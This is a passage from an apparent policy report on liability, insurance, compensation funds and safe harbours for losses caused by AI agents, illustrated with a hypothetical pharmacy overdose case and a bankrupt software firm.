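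*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes something similar for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, nobody else could be sued for them, and the law would cap the damages. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap may reward carelessness less than it seems to. In the example of the firm worth 1 billion euros, a 20-billion cap with compulsory insurance would give victims 20 times as much as they would otherwise get. If Alphabet had caused the same disaster, the cap could leave victims with much less than they would get without one.

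A pool also gives each laboratory a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, though that may not be enough to make them act. American nuclear operators had shared the cost of a large accident since 1975, but they set up an effective body to police one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI has far fewer leading developers than the United States has reactors, so each developer would have to contribute much more to build a pool of the same size.

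### Funds and safe harbours

A compensation fund can pay victims without proof of fault. The US vaccine injury programme, which vaccine makers finance, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. The US oil spill fund gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel. It pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money.

The weakness of such funds is that careful and careless companies usually contribute at the same rate. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examined this problem for underground fuel tanks. When one American state stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks and left owners to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%. The effect might be smaller for AI, because AI models are harder to inspect than fuel tanks.

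A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it meets certain conditions. Under SB 813, a bill California considered in 2025, private organisations would have audited and certified developers, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) warns that auditors who depend on developers for income might compete by being lenient. An audit could also be out of date within weeks.

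Haykel calls liability the stick, safe harbours the carrot and no-fault compensation the net, and wants lawmakers to explore combining them. The report doesn't work out a single scheme. It suggests protecting only developers that pass outside audits and join a compensation fund, or protecting developers from claims by the customers who chose the agent but not from claims by third parties. In the pharmacy case, the second version would stop the chain from suing a certified software firm over its 200,000 euros, while leaving the wholesaler free to sue. That version would suit a large chain better than a small pharmacy, because only the chain can negotiate.

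| Arrangement | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Victims of companies that couldn't otherwise pay | Small companies that can't afford the premiums |
| Liability cap with a shared pool | Victims of a disaster that a small developer causes | Victims of a giant that could have paid more, and careful developers that pay for a careless one |
| Compensation fund | Victims who can't prove fault | Careful companies that contribute at the same rate as careless ones |
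| Safe harbour | Developers that pass the audit | Victims of faults that the audit missed |

### If the software firm goes bankrupt

Suppose the software firm in the pharmacy case fails soon after the overdose, with 33,000 euros left. If it owed the patient, the wholesaler and the chain their full losses and had no other creditors, each would recover a tenth of its losses. The patient would receive 8,000 euros, the wholesaler 5,000 and the chain 20,000.

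Under negligence law, the patient could still recover all 80,000 euros from the chain if the chain had been careless. The chain would then be unable to collect most of the firm's share. If that share were 32,000 euros, for example, the chain might collect only about a tenth of it. The wholesaler would probably still bear its own loss.

Under the European directive on defective products, the patient could recover the full 80,000 euros from the laboratory if its model was defective, much as Vitek's patients tried to recover from DuPont. If the only defect was in the firm's own software, the patient would have to sue the chain for negligence or turn to a national compensation scheme. Strict liability for developers, like that in the CLAIM Act, could make the laboratory pay both the patient and the wholesaler, a total of 130,000 euros.

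Compulsory insurance for software firms would protect the patient without involving the laboratory, provided the law kept the cover going for several years after a firm closes. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the firm stopped paying its premiums in March and the patient sued in June, there might be no cover, even though the overdose happened in January. Even without such a law, the chain could have asked to see the firm's policy before buying the agent, but the patient and the wholesaler had no chance to do so.
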